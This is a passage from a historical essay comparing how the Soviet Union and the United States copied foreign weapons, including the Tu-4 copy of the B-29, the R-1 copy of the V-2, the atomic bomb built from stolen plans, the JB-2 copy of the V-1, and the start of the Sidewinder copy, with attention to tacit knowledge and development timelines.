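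Soviet industry could not, however, make tyres large enough for the bomber. Hardesty writes that the Soviets sent agents to buy B-29 tyres as war surplus in the West. In the first part of its article, Ingenium mentions a Soviet attempt to buy wheels, tyres and brakes in 1946, but does not record whether it succeeded. Measuring a tyre does not supply the rubber compound or the machinery to mould it, so a part that looked simple could still be hard to make.

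Tupolev's team copied even a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact interior paint scheme. According to Kerber, they did this so that Beria's police could not accuse them of disobeying Stalin. At the same time, Tupolev was quietly changing more important things that an inspector was less likely to notice. Western stories about the Tu-4 tend to mock the exactness of the copying. Kerber told Hardesty that these stories were partly true but that Westerners had misunderstood the reason for it. Hardesty dismisses one of them, that workers reproduced anti-aircraft damage to the wings, as an exaggeration.

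### From Kazan to the regiments

The Kazan factory had to install new machine tools, templates and jigs while its workers learned to use them. Many worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. A full-scale mock-up was ready by late summer 1946, and the crews who would test the Tu-4 trained on *Ramp Tramp*. The first Tu-4 left the factory on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May.

Tupolev's bureau also designed a passenger version, the Tu-70, and built the first one by joining a new fuselage to the wings and tail of the dismantled B-29. It flew on 27 November 1946, before the copied bomber did. This showed that the bureau could already combine its own design work with American parts, but it did not test whether Soviet factories could make those parts.

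A German newspaper reported the copying that same month, but most aviation experts did not believe it because they thought the Soviet aircraft industry was too backward. On 3 August 1947, three Tu-4s flew over an air show near Moscow, and Western observers at first took them for the three missing B-29s. Then a fourth aircraft, the Tu-70, appeared. Its passenger fuselage showed that it was not one of the missing bombers, and the observers had to accept that the Soviets were making their own.

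The new bomber's engines soon began to overheat and sometimes caught fire, its propellers ran out of control, and its de-icing equipment failed. Vladimir Rigmant, director of the Tupolev company's museum, told an audience in 2001 that "our engines caught on fire as well as the American ones". On one flight a test pilot ordered his crew to parachute from a burning aircraft. Nine of the eleven had jumped by the time the fire died down, and he landed it safely. Another pilot landed with only part of his undercarriage extended. Kerber remembered a flight from Kazan on which hot air filled the cabin and nobody could get the cooling to work.

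Some of these failures came from the B-29 itself rather than from bad copying. It had gone into combat while still full of faults, and the three specimens in Moscow all dated from its first year or so of production, so they lacked the improvements the Americans made later. The Soviets also added a problem by using a new engine, the ASh-73. Nothing they learned from dismantling a Wright R-3350 could prove that the new engine would be reliable, so Shvetsov's bureau had to find and correct its weaknesses through testing and use, much as Wright's engineers had done with theirs.

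The Tu-4 became properly operational in 1948 and 1949. By 1950 the Soviet long-range air force had nine regiments with 32 Tu-4s each, or 288 aircraft. In October 1951 a Tu-4 dropped a Soviet atomic bomb in a test.

Nobody is sure how many Tu-4s the factories built. Totals of 845 and 847 are common, and CBS News rounded the number to 850. But the aviation writer Nikolay Yakubovich arrived at 1,296 from papers in the Russian State Archive of the Economy. Nuclear Companion reproduces his table, in which output begins with 17 aircraft in 1948, climbs to 161 in 1949 and peaks at 421 in 1951. The Kazan factory's own figure of 644 and an estimate of 480 for the Kuibyshev factory add up to 1,124, without counting the third factory in Moscow. If both are roughly right, 847 is too low. Hardesty gives 845 as the size of the fleet. That would fit Yakubovich's table fairly well if it meant aircraft in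 service around the end of 1951, when the factories had delivered 911.

### What copying saved

The Soviet copy first flew almost 23 months after Stalin's order. Boeing took slightly longer with the original, whose first prototype flew on 21 September 1942. That was nearly 25 months after Boeing received its order for two prototypes, which History of War's *Boeing B-29 Superfortress* dates to 24 August 1940, and 24 and a half months after the contract's approval, which Nuclear Companion's contract list dates to 6 September. Both dates may be right, since R. Ray Ortensie, a US Air Force historian, writes in *"Battle of Kansas" and the Birth of the Superfortress* that by the end of August the head of the air corps was ready to send the contract up for formal approval.

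By this measure copying saved the Soviets two months at most. But Boeing's first aircraft was a prototype without guns, and the first Tu-4 came from the factory that was to mass-produce it. The two programmes compare differently at later stages:

| Stage | B-29 | Months from contract approval | Tu-4 | Months from Stalin's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | 21 September 1942 | 24½ | 19 May 1947 | 23 |
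| First aircraft off the production line | July 1943 | about 34 | 28 February 1947 | 20 |
| About 150 aircraft | April 1944 | about 44 | late 1949 | about 52 |

The last row uses Ortensie's figure for B-29s that had left for Asia by the end of April 1944 and Yakubovich's for Tu-4s built. This makes the Soviets look slightly better by comparison, because the Americans had built more B-29s than they had sent.

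The copiers took about 14 months less than Boeing to reach the production line because the captured B-29s served as their prototypes. Reidel's crews had tested the handling before anyone had made a drawing, and the engineers knew that the shape would fly and that the wings would carry the load. Boeing had learned such things by flying its own prototypes. In February 1943 an engine fire spread into the wing of the second one, which crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing the test pilot, his entire crew and twenty people on the ground.

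The Soviet Union had lost its lead by the time either country had bombers in quantity. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Americans were producing for a war while the Soviet economy was recovering from one. By the time the first B-29 flew, the US government had ordered 1,665 and set aside $1.5 billion for their airframes. Even so, a factory that has an aircraft to copy still has to train its workers and find reliable suppliers. The drawings reached Kazan ten months after Stalin's order, and the air force could not depend on the copied bombers for another two to three years.

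American industry had also struggled at this stage with its own design. Ortensie reports that of the 97 B-29s built by January 1944, only 16 were serviceable. When General Henry Arnold visited the Kansas bases that March, he found parts missing and nobody clearly in charge. Contractors had to drop other work to get about 150 aircraft ready. The B-29 was hard to produce in numbers partly because of the aircraft itself, so the Soviets faced the same difficulty even though they knew what the finished machine looked like.

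Stalin's real alternative to copying the B-29 was Tupolev's Samolet 64. According to Kerber, Tupolev thought it could potentially fly farther than the B-29 with more bombs, and at first he considered the copying foolhardy. Any designer might prefer his own aircraft, however, and the Samolet 64 existed only on paper, while the B-29's performance was known. The design was also behind schedule and, as Boyne notes, lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. A new airframe would not have supplied that equipment.

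Stalin could have kept the Samolet 64 and ordered the factories to copy only the American equipment. The Tu-70 suggests that Tupolev could have managed such a mixture. But Tupolev would then have had to design a new airframe around equipment that did not exist yet, and any change in the equipment's size or weight could have altered his design. Copying the whole aircraft avoided this problem. *Ingenium* puts the likely service date of a Soviet-designed bomber in the early 1950s, which would mean that copying saved one to five years. Nobody can check this estimate against what happened, but it is a more relevant measure than the two-month advantage over Boeing, because the Soviet Union could not have repeated Boeing's work as quickly as Boeing did it.

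Copying the B-29 gave the Soviet Union a bomber designed for another country's war. The Americans had flown B-29s against Japan from bases within about 1,500 miles. The Soviet Union had no comparable bases near the United States, and a Tu-4 could reach Chicago or New York only on a one-way flight. The design was also nearly ten years old when the Tu-4 entered service. In the Korean War the Soviets saw how vulnerable American B-29s were to jets, and by 1954 they were withdrawing the Tu-4.

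### What the Soviets already had

The Soviets knew far more about American aircraft than they could have learned from the three B-29s that landed. Besides the licensed Wright engines, they had B-25 bombers received under Lend-Lease, and they had repaired damaged B-17s and at least one B-24 that came into their hands. The regiment that took over *Ramp Tramp* in July 1945 flew 19 B-25s and 12 B-17s. Tupolev's chief deputy, Dmitry Markov, had earlier worked on adapting an American Vultee aircraft to Soviet production.

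Engineers at Tupolev's bureau also had the manuals that had helped Reidel fly the B-29, and they used them while designing the Tu-4. According to Hardesty, Soviet intelligence already had manuals, photographs and stolen technical material on the B-29 by 1942. He does not say how detailed these were, and the aircraft had barely flown by then, so it is hard to judge how much they helped. The manuals from the landed aircraft must have mattered more. A maintenance manual explains what each system is for and which readings are normal, so engineers do not have to guess these things from the hardware.

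Soviet factories also had experience building aircraft in enormous numbers, though most were simple ones. During the war they had produced 33,000 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft with a largely unskilled workforce. The Tu-4 was a great leap in quality, but the country already had a large aircraft industry, experienced engineers and a government that could make 900 organisations put one project first. The B-29 is therefore weak evidence that a country can copy whatever it captures, because a state without that base might have gained very little from the same three aircraft and their manuals.

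### What Soviet industry learned

To make the Tu-4, Soviet factories had to adopt alloys, plastics, electronics and inspection methods that were new to them. Boyne thinks the project modernised the whole industry, down to its smallest parts suppliers, and that this mattered more than anything the bomber did in service. Hardesty agrees that it modernised the industry quickly but adds that the Soviets remained technologically behind. He also thinks Tupolev's way of running the project influenced Sergei Korolev, who later used the same system of responsible officials in the Soviet space programme.

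The later work of the three Tu-4 factories supports these broad claims, although the Soviets were also learning from other foreign technology in the same years. The Kazan factory began producing the Tu-16 jet bomber in 1953, the Moscow factory the four-jet M-4 bomber in 1954, and the Kuibyshev factory the Tu-95 turboprop bomber in 1955. All three were Soviet designs, and the Tu-95 had the range that the Tu-4 lacked.

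## Does captured hardware do better than stolen plans or recruited engineers?

While Tupolev's engineers were copying the B-29, the Soviet government was also acquiring other foreign weapons technology. Its spies had obtained papers on the American atomic bomb, its army had overrun part of the German rocket programme, and in 1946 it bought jet engines from Britain. All these projects started within about a year and a half, under the same ruler and in the same war-damaged economy, so they allow a better comparison of plans, hardware and people than cases from different countries and decades.

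### Plans without a specimen

The Soviet Union never had an American atomic bomb to take apart, but it had thousands of pages of stolen documents. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a set of reading notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes two descriptions of this material. In September 1944 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote to Beria about some 3,000 pages of new espionage material, in addition to a large collection he had already reviewed. After the war the physicist Yakov Terletsky joined the secret-police department that handled atomic espionage and found about 10,000 pages in its safes, mostly classified American reports, including accounts of the basic experiments on nuclear reactions and reactors. By the summer of 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had also passed on a description of the plutonium bomb.

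On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviet leadership set up a special committee under Beria to build an atomic bomb. The Soviets first tested one four years later, on 29 August 1949, using a device that closely followed the American plutonium design. The Americans had taken just under three years from the founding of the Manhattan Project in August 1942 to their own first test. Even with the American plans, the Soviets took about a year longer, though they were also much poorer.

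MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, offer a reason why plans might save so little time. They use the history of how nuclear weapons spread and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to developing them. They think that if every designer retired without training a successor, people who later wanted a bomb would partly have to reinvent it, even with the old papers.

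According to a summary written for The Independent, the Manhattan Project's physicists expected the difficulty to lie in producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium, not in turning it into a bomb. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work there would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering design that the physicists had underestimated.

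This is good evidence that designing the first bomb took more engineering than clever people expected. It is weaker evidence about how hard it is to copy a stolen design, because it does not show how much of that engineering the copier has to repeat. A Soviet engineer who knew which arrangement had worked could at least skip the failed ones.

Another possible explanation for the four years is the time it took to produce plutonium. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which stolen plans could not supply. The Soviet Union started with very little uranium and no reactor for making plutonium in quantity. Its first such reactor began running in June 1948, fourteen months before the test. If the designers were ready before the plutonium was, more skilful designers would not have brought the test forward.

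The dates fit this objection well, and it probably explains more of the delay than any shortage of design skill. But tacit knowledge was still necessary, because running a reactor and extracting plutonium take skill too. The reactor had to stop for major repairs early in 1949. Plutonium can be delayed by a shortage of uranium ore, a complementary input that neither papers nor a specimen would contain, or by repeated reactor breakdowns, which reflect a lack of process knowledge. The date of the test cannot show how much each contributed.

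*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) opens with a list, which Dennis calls incomplete, of what a nuclear weapons state needs. It starts with enriched uranium or plutonium and goes on to include physicists, chemists, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. Stolen documents supply none of these, although they may save some of the people a lot of work.

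The stolen plans saved the Soviets less work than they could have. Beria feared that the Americans had planted false information, and he let only a few physicists around Kurchatov see the material. Many of the bomb's designers therefore repeated measurements that spies had already delivered. This gave the managers an independent check, but it also makes the four years a poor measure of what a team could do if everyone in it could read the plans.

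The bomb papers had a great advantage over most stolen plans because everybody knew after Hiroshima that the weapon worked. In May 1945 a Soviet engineer at Peenemünde, the German rocket centre on the Baltic, found a report by Eugen Sänger and Irene Bredt on a piloted rocket bomber that would skip along the top of the atmosphere. Nobody had shown that such a bomber would work, but Stalin was fascinated. The version that Soviet engineers studied in 1947 was to fly 12,000 km and needed an engine with 100 tons of thrust, four times as much as any engine they had. One Soviet reviewer thought it would take another decade.

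Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, reports that Stalin asked German specialists whether the Sänger bomber was feasible, that they were also sceptical, and that ballistic missiles then replaced the project. The engineers who studied the Sänger report had to consider that the bomber might be impossible, whereas Kurchatov's team could assume that they had made a mistake when something did not work.

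### The V-2 and the people who came with it

The German V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, carried a one-ton warhead about 240 km. German forces fired it at London and other cities from September 1944. That month Soviet troops overran a V-2 test range in Poland and sent fuel tanks, combustion chambers and pieces of the guidance system to Moscow. Harrison writes that engineers there examined them with "slack-jawed incredulity". The missile was 15 or 20 times more powerful than the largest liquid-fuelled rocket yet built in the Soviet Union.

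At the end of the war the Americans took the best of what remained: Wernher von Braun, most of the leading engineers, about 100 missiles and 14 tons of technical documents. The Soviets found ten complete missiles in Germany and recruited one senior man, the guidance specialist Helmut Gröttrup, who did not want to leave Germany. They replaced some of the missing paperwork from a consignment of German government documents stranded in Prague, and in Vienna they found papers on the guidance system.

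The Soviets then put German engineers back to work near the old V-2 factory at Nordhausen. Boris Chertok, a Soviet guidance engineer, set up a joint institute there called Rabe. In his memoirs, *Rockets and People*, Chertok describes how it became part of a larger Institute Nordhausen, with Sergei Korolev as second-in-command. By spring 1946 about 1,200 German rocket specialists were working in the Soviet zone. They filled gaps in the documents and finished incomplete designs.

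Gröttrup's people also got components from the British and American zones, where many of the V-2's suppliers now were, by bartering food, tobacco and alcohol. A captured missile might carry the name of the firm that made a valve, but someone who had worked in the programme could find out who still had valves to trade.

In October 1946, without warning, Soviet officials put the rocket specialists and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. About 150 of the specialists went to work for Korolev's institute near Moscow or its branch on an island in Lake Seliger. A year later, at the new Kapustin Yar range, the Soviets launched eleven V-2s that they and the Germans had assembled largely from German parts. Five reached their targets, which Harrison says roughly equalled the German success rate in the war. The second missile landed about 180 km off target, and two of the Germans, Magnus and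 Hoch, were instrumental in finding the fault. A captured specimen is not much help in finding a fault, since it may have the same one.

### From the V-2 to the R-1

Launching V-2s showed that the Soviets could use the weapon, but producing it from Soviet materials was harder. The copy, called the R-1, looked almost the same but had a redesigned tail and instrument compartment, and a guidance system modified partly to suit Soviet factories. Korolev had warned the government that the job would take more than copying German technology and substituting Soviet materials.

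The V-2 contained many steels and other alloys, as well as seals, gaskets and insulation, that Soviet industry did not produce, according to a review of Chertok's second volume published on the website Fourmilab. Zak adds in *R-1 rocket* that the Soviets had to recreate the production processes for the German alloys, and that the flight control system was one of the main obstacles. Having German engineers available did not solve the materials problem, because a rocket engineer can say which rubber the seals need, but the people who knew how to make it had worked for a different employer.

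The *Fourmilab* review suggests that copying foreign technology may be harder than developing one's own. This is partly right, because designers who start afresh can choose materials that their own factories already make, whereas copiers need materials chosen to suit another country's suppliers. But the V-2 needed unusual materials largely because of what it did, so a Soviet design of similar power would have needed many of them too.

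The first R-1 to leave the pad, in September 1948, veered about 50 degrees off course. On 10 October, another flew 288 km to its target area. Zak writes that the Soviets launched nine R-1s that autumn and seven hit their targets. Harrison also reports that seven reached the target, but out of twelve launches. Apparently only one missile landed in the designated area of 16 by 8 km, so both counts are too high if "target" means that area. The army accepted the R-1 in November 1950, according to Wikipedia's *R-1 (missile)*.

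Harrison dates the conception of the V-2 to 1936 and its first tests to 1942, so the Germans took about six years to fly it and eight to use it in war. In May 1946, Stalin signed the decree ordering a copy. The Soviets flew one successfully less than two and a half years later and put it into service after four and a half, which suggests that copying saved a lot of time. The saving looks more modest if the count starts with the first fragments in September 1944, which makes it four years to a successful flight and six to service.

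### How much the German engineers mattered

Harrison ranks the practical concept, meaning the knowledge that a missile like the V-2 was possible, as the Soviet Union's most valuable gain from Germany. He ranks the missiles, documents and factories second and the German engineers last. He admits that economists would expect the reverse, since they usually treat skilled people as the most valuable asset. He argues that the value of each depended on what the Soviets already had. They had capable rocket engineers and some facilities, but before the V-2 they had not seriously pursued a missile of that kind.

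He also argues that the Soviets wasted the Germans' expertise. Officials isolated them and told them almost nothing about the Soviet programme. Korolev had lost six years of rocket work to imprisonment and did not intend to follow German designs. Valentin Glushko, the chief engine designer, ignored the German propulsion experts assigned to him and soon let them go. Gröttrup's group designed its own missile with a range of 600 km, in competition with a project of Korolev's, but the ministry could not afford to build both. In December 1948 the institute's council declined to approve the German design. The V-2 had been the work of a team, and moving its members around to suit different ministries destroyed the teamwork. This fits Collins's point about tacit knowledge that belongs to a community.

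The ranking is reasonable for the Soviet Union, but it is weak evidence of what recruited engineers can do in general. Most of the leading engineers had gone to America, and those the Soviets got were most useful in 1945 and 1946, when they worked alongside Soviet engineers in familiar surroundings. Judging them mainly by their years on the island makes them look less valuable than they were. Harrison thinks the Germans probably mattered more to the Americans, who had less rocket experience of their own compared with what von Braun's team brought.

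Yet the American case does not show that recruiting the original team is enough. The United States had the best people, most of the documents and far more missiles, and it began launching V-2s in April 1946, a year and a half before the Soviets. But the Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit, in 1957. The United States could already reach Soviet territory with bombers and overseas bases, so it was in less of a hurry to build long-range missiles. Soviet atomic bombs were also bulkier than American ones, and Harrison points out that the Soviets built very powerful rockets to carry them, which turned out to be good for launching satellites.

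Korolev, like Tupolev, would have preferred to skip the copy. By early 1947 he was asking for approval of the R-2, which would fly twice as far as the R-1, but the government told him to concentrate on the R-1. Harrison dates the first successful R-2 tests to the middle of 1949, less than a year after the R-1 flew, and its deployment to 1951. The R-2's quick success is at least as good an argument for making the copy as for calling it a detour. The R-2 was a stretched V-2 with a more powerful version of the same engine, and factories that had never produced a large missile had learned to make the materials, cables and welds by working on the R-1.

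### An engine bought new

Soviet designers were further behind in jet engines. Harrison notes that the Soviet Union lacked the metallurgy and fuel science a turbojet required during the war, and that the first Soviet-designed turbojet appeared only in 1945, for ground tests. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union its Nene, one of the most powerful jet engines in the world. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau copied it without a licence as the RD-45, which went into production in 1948. The MiG-15 fighter, which used the copy, entered service in 1949 and was fighting in Korea in 1950.

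Buying the engine had advantages over capturing one. The Soviets got new Nenes, and enough of them to run some and dismantle others. The delegation that went to Britain to arrange the purchase included Klimov and an alloys specialist, so the people who would do the copying could meet the makers. Aircraft designers could also start work while Soviet factories were still learning to make the engine. The first MiG-15 prototype flew at the end of 1947 with an imported Nene.

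The Soviets were better prepared by then than in 1945, because their factories had already put two captured German turbojets into production. Those engines were less powerful than the Nene and wore out quickly, but the workers who made them had learned something about turbine blades before the first Nene arrived. The RD-45 went from purchase to service faster than the other projects. It also had the most suitable preparation, and an engine is a much smaller job than a bomber or a missile.

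### What the dates can and cannot show

The times in the table run from the decision to copy or, for the engine, from the purchase. For the bomb, the first drop from an aircraft is a rough substitute for entry into service.

| Soviet project | What the Soviets obtained | What they lacked | Years to first success | Years to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | About 10,000 pages of reports and a description of the design | A specimen, plutonium, anyone who had built a bomb | 4 (test, August 1949) | About 6 (air drop, October 1951) |
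| R-1 missile | Ten complete V-2s, many parts, some documents, mostly second-rank German engineers | Most of the leading engineers, many alloys and non-metals | 2½ (flight, October 1948) | 4½ (November 1950) |
| RD-45 jet engine | New engines and some contact with the maker | A licence and the maker's production methods | About 2 (production, 1948) | About 3 (1949) |
| Tu-4 bomber | Three flyable B-29s, a wreck and manuals | The makers, sheet metal in the right thicknesses, large tyres | 2 (flight, May 1947) | 3 to 4 (1948–49) |

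All three projects that had a specimen succeeded sooner than the bomb project, which had only papers. But the bomb was also the only project that required an entirely new industry to make one of its materials, which may partly explain the difference. If the Soviets had captured an intact American bomb in August 1945, they would have had exact dimensions and enough plutonium for one weapon, but they would still have needed a reactor to make a second. If that reactor had still started in June 1948, copying from hardware would have looked about as slow as copying from papers.

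Whether documents are more useful than hardware depends on the kind of documents. With a complete set of Boeing's production drawings, Tupolev's team could have saved much of the nine months they spent on drawing. They would also have had the tolerances and many of the heat treatments from the start, although they would still have had to find Soviet materials. Good drawings might therefore have been more useful for copying the aircraft than the aircraft itself. The spies' 10,000 pages, however, were mostly research reports rather than the drawings and instructions that a factory uses.

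None of the four projects relied on a single channel. The R-1 used all three, the B-29s came with manuals, and the Nene's buyers met its makers. The bomb project, which relied on stolen plans, also had German specialists to draw on, since the Soviets moved a first group, mainly atomic scientists, to their own territory in the summer of 1945. The copiers' circumstances also differed. More than 900 factories and institutes worked on the Tu-4, whereas 35 institutes and 18 factories contributed to the R-1. At Korolev's institute, engineers used equipment boxes as drawing tables, the workshop roofs leaked, and at least 1,832 people quit in 1946. If the missile took longer than the bomber to reach the troops, poor working conditions and staff losses may have been as much the reason as anything the engineers could not learn from the V-2.

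Four successes also make copying look more reliable than it was. Stalin's decree of May 1946 ordered copies of two German missiles, the V-2 and an anti-aircraft missile called Wasserfall. The same institute worked on both, again with captured parts, documents and help from Germans. The Soviet armed forces never adopted the copy of Wasserfall. The Germans had built thousands of V-2s and fired them in war, but they had never finished developing Wasserfall, so the design the Soviets copied still had unsolved problems.

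## Why were the V-1 and the Sidewinder missile copied so quickly?

Tupolev's engineers needed almost two years to get a copied bomber into the air, but in 1944 American engineers launched a copy of the German V-1 about three months after they received the wreckage. The V-1, an early cruise missile, was a small pilotless aeroplane with a jet engine and nearly a ton of explosive. A gyroscopic autopilot kept it on course, while a propeller on the nose measured the distance flown and then triggered a dive. Germany began firing V-1s at London in June 1944.

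Hartley Rowe, a technical adviser to General Eisenhower, spent two weeks watching V-1s narrowly miss the house where he was staying. On 30 June he wrote to Washington urging the United States to copy the missile using American materials and whatever controls were already available. Quigg (2014), in *JB-2*, quotes him calling this a job "for a clever sheet metal worker and not an airplane designer".

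### From wreckage to a running engine

The parts came from V-1s that had crashed without exploding. Mailes, in *The JB-2 and the Dawn of the Sled Track*, an official Air Force history, says they reached Wright Field, the Army Air Forces' engineering centre in Ohio, on 9 July 1944. But Werrell (1985), in *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, says 2,500 pounds of parts left Britain on 12 July and arrived the next night, and Quigg also gives the 13th. Major Ezra Kotcher, who ran the project, called the shipment "junk", but Quigg reports that a scientist who travelled with it also brought construction plans, which presumably came from people who had examined other wrecks in Britain.

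A duplicate engine was running on 1 August, about three weeks after the parts arrived. It contained both German and American components, so it did not yet prove that American factories could make every part. General Arnold ordered 1,000 missiles that day, and the contracts followed the next day. Ford was to make the engines and Republic Aviation the airframes, although Republic passed most of its work to Willys-Overland, the maker of the jeep. Republic delivered the first missile on 8 September. Werrell writes that the first copy was complete within three weeks, which may refer to one built by hand at Wright Field. The Army Air Forces called the copy the JB-2, for "jet bomb", and the Navy later called its version the Loon.

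The V-1 was unusually easy to copy. Its makers built it from cheap sheet steel instead of aircraft aluminium, and it burned ordinary petrol. Its engine, a pulsejet, was essentially a long tube with spring-steel shutters at the front. Incoming air pushed the shutters open, and each explosion of fuel slammed them shut, about 47 times a second. The engine had no turbine, so the copiers did not have to reproduce turbine blades.

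The constant explosions would eventually have shaken the engine and airframe to pieces, but a V-1 flew only once, for about half an hour. The Americans therefore did not need long-lasting parts, and a JB-2 engine that survived half an hour on a test stand was good enough.

American engineers had also been trying to build flying bombs for almost thirty years. Elmer Sperry, an inventor of gyroscopic instruments, began testing an automatic pilot for one in 1915. In 1918 the Army tested the "Kettering Bug", a small pilotless biplane, near Dayton, where Wright Field was later built. It took off from a cart on a track and measured its distance with a wind-driven counter, much as the V-1 did. Neither project produced a usable weapon. Engineers at Wright Field would therefore have understood most of what they found in the V-1 wreckage, and the main novelty was the engine.

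The Germans took over a decade to develop that engine, starting with the pulsejet experiments of Paul Schmidt, an engineer in Munich, in 1928. The Americans copied it in three weeks. Once the Germans had a suitable engine, the rest went quickly. The German air force approved the V-1 in June 1942, and its engineers launched one from the ground on 24 December. The Americans were only about three months faster from approval to first ground launch.

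### The launcher left behind in France

A pulsejet is too weak to launch a missile from a standstill, so something else must first accelerate the missile to perhaps 200 miles an hour. The Germans did this with a long ramp. Because the ramp stayed at the launch site, the V-1 wreckage in England contained no launching equipment.

Early in 1944, before the first V-1 fell on London, the Army Air Forces had already built replicas of the launch sites at Eglin Field in Florida to find out how best to bomb them. The builders worked from aerial photographs, sketches and reports from the French Resistance, and finished in twelve days. They knew more about the shape of the buildings than about the machinery. Quigg writes that the Americans did not know what powered the ramps until Allied troops captured a site in September. According to Mailes, intelligence reports described the mechanism by about the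 middle of August. By either date, the Americans had already hired the chemical company Monsanto to supply booster rockets.

The Germans had also started with rockets, but found them unsatisfactory and changed to a piston driven along a tube in the ramp by gas from a chemical reaction. The Americans had unknowingly chosen a method that the Germans had tried and given up. They could not have learned this even from a missile in perfect condition.

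The Army Air Forces first launched a JB-2 on the Florida coast on 12 October, five weeks after the first missile was delivered. They had spent part of that time building the test site, and they also wanted six missiles in hand before launching any. The first missile left the ramp too slowly and fell into the sea after two miles. For the second test the crew used six rockets instead of five, and the violent acceleration stopped the engine. The next three tests also failed, the last when the missile exploded on the ramp. The sixth missile flew nine miles at 400 miles an hour.

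Failures continued after that. In one November test, two rockets exploded and the missile crashed just beyond the ramp. In another, the launching cart failed to drop away and beat against the missile until it knocked the tail off. Quigg attributes ten crashes in the first seventeen launches to launching problems. Rockets were also scarce, and the crews could not test for most of November.

The record improved quickly in the new year. The first and last rows of this table come from Werrell and the middle two from Quigg. They may have counted successes slightly differently, since Mailes reports three good flights among the first eight.

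| Up to | Launches so far | Successes so far | Success rate since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 1944 | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Mid-January 1945 | 24 | 9 | 50% |
| Early April 1945 | 71 | 47 | 81% |
| June 1945 | 164 | 128 | 87% |

German crews had succeeded in only 28 of their first 68 ground launches, or 41%. The Americans did better over a similar number, as one would expect, because they were testing a finished design and mainly had to work out how to launch it. Kotcher later listed four things that had been especially valuable to the project, none of which concerned taking the V-1 apart: the launching tracks, the rockets, the beach site and his freedom to make large decisions without interference.

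A captured German ramp reached Eglin in January 1945. One of the chemicals that drove its piston was in short supply, so the Americans ordered a steam boiler to do the same job. The ramp gave the engineers a second launch method and ideas for a third, but rocket launches were becoming reliable without it. That spring, test crews made 35 launches with few failures from ramps only 40 or 50 feet long, one of them on a trailer. The German ramp was 150 feet long and fixed in place, which had made it an easy target. If the Americans had captured one in July 1944, they might have avoided some months of failed launches, but they might also have settled for an inferior launcher.

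### Numbers and accuracy

In January 1945 Arnold raised the order to 75,000 missiles and wanted to be able to launch 500 a day within a year. Werrell reports official estimates that the plan would cost $1.5 billion and take up a quarter of Allied shipping to Europe. The War Department refused an order that large, and the Army Air Forces settled for about 12,000. Production stopped when the war ended in September, after the factories had delivered almost 1,400. No JB-2 was used in combat. The gap between 75,000 and 1,400 is therefore a poor measure of how hard the missile was to manufacture, although Mailes notes that Willys-Overland struggled to meet its monthly quotas.

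The copy was also as inaccurate as the original. When crews set the course and distance before launch, as the Germans did, test missiles missed by an average of more than eight miles at a range of 127 miles. Such a weapon could hit a large city but not a factory. In September 1944 Arnold asked for a version that operators could steer by radio while a ground radar tracked it. The first guided tests were no better, with an average error, according to Werrell, of about six miles at 80 miles and almost double that at 127.

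Accuracy improved after the war. In tests in Utah between September 1945 and January 1946, guided missiles landed within half a mile to a mile and a half of the target at ranges of up to 85 miles. Werrell cites a postwar average error of a quarter of a mile at 100 miles, compared with five miles at 150 miles for missiles with preset controls. The quarter-mile figure looks optimistic given the Utah results, but guidance clearly made the missiles much more accurate. The Americans had no German example of the guidance system to copy, and they took about a year to get it right, roughly four times as long as they had needed to get the copied missile onto a ramp.

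### Northrop's original design

On 1 July 1944, days before the V-1 parts arrived, the Army Air Forces ordered thirteen JB-1 flying bombs, an American design from Jack Northrop's aircraft company. The JB-1 was a "flying wing" with almost no fuselage, and it was meant to carry two 2,000-pound bombs, more than twice the V-1's load, for 200 miles. Northrop saved time by shrinking the templates for a rocket-powered aircraft it was already developing.

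The JB-1's two turbojets produced only half the thrust that Northrop expected. At its first launch, on 7 December, the missile climbed steeply, stalled and crashed about 400 yards from the ramp. Northrop then replaced both engines with a single pulsejet from the JB-2 programme and renamed the missile the JB-10. According to Werrell, only two of the JB-10's ten test flights were at least partly successful, and the longest covered 26 miles. Mailes counts four trials and one success. Each JB-10 cost about $55,425, against $8,620 for a JB-2, because Northrop had built a missile to the standards of a piloted aircraft.

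The two programmes started within days of each other, for the same customer, and both launched their missiles with rockets from the same Florida site. Their early results do not clearly favour copying over original design. The JB-1 flew only once, and the JB-2 failed five times before it flew properly. By Werrell's figures, the JB-2 succeeded in only two of its first ten launches, the same as the JB-10. One difference was that everybody knew the V-1 worked, as with the atomic bomb, so it made sense to blame the launcher and try again.

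The JB-10's failures are still somewhat more informative, because it flew in 1945, when crews had largely solved the launching problems. Werrell attributes its short range to instability in flight, so the copied engine did not make up for an untried airframe. The comparison cannot show whether the JB-2 did better because the Germans had already proved its design or because that design was much simpler, since Northrop's JB-10 was both new and elaborate.

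### The Sidewinder and the K-13

The Sidewinder is a small air-to-air missile that steers towards the heat of its target's engines. A US Navy team under William McLean developed it at China Lake in California, largely against the wishes of the Navy's weapons bureaus, which wanted a bigger missile guided by radar. Young (2021) explains in *Freedom's "Flying Snake"* that McLean required simplicity from the start. The missile had to be no larger than an existing five-inch rocket, and his team used mostly parts that the Navy already had or could adapt. The missile first worked in September 1953 and was in full service on aircraft carriers by July 1956.

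In September 1958 Taiwanese fighters fired Sidewinders at Chinese MiG-17s and shot down at least four. The usual story is that one missile hit a MiG without exploding, and the pilot flew home with it stuck in his aircraft. The Soviet Union learned that China had at least one Sidewinder and, after some argument, persuaded the Chinese to hand one over. The job of copying it went to Ivan Toropov's Moscow design bureau, later called Vympel. He was apparently the same Toropov whose team had reproduced the B-29's remote-controlled guns.

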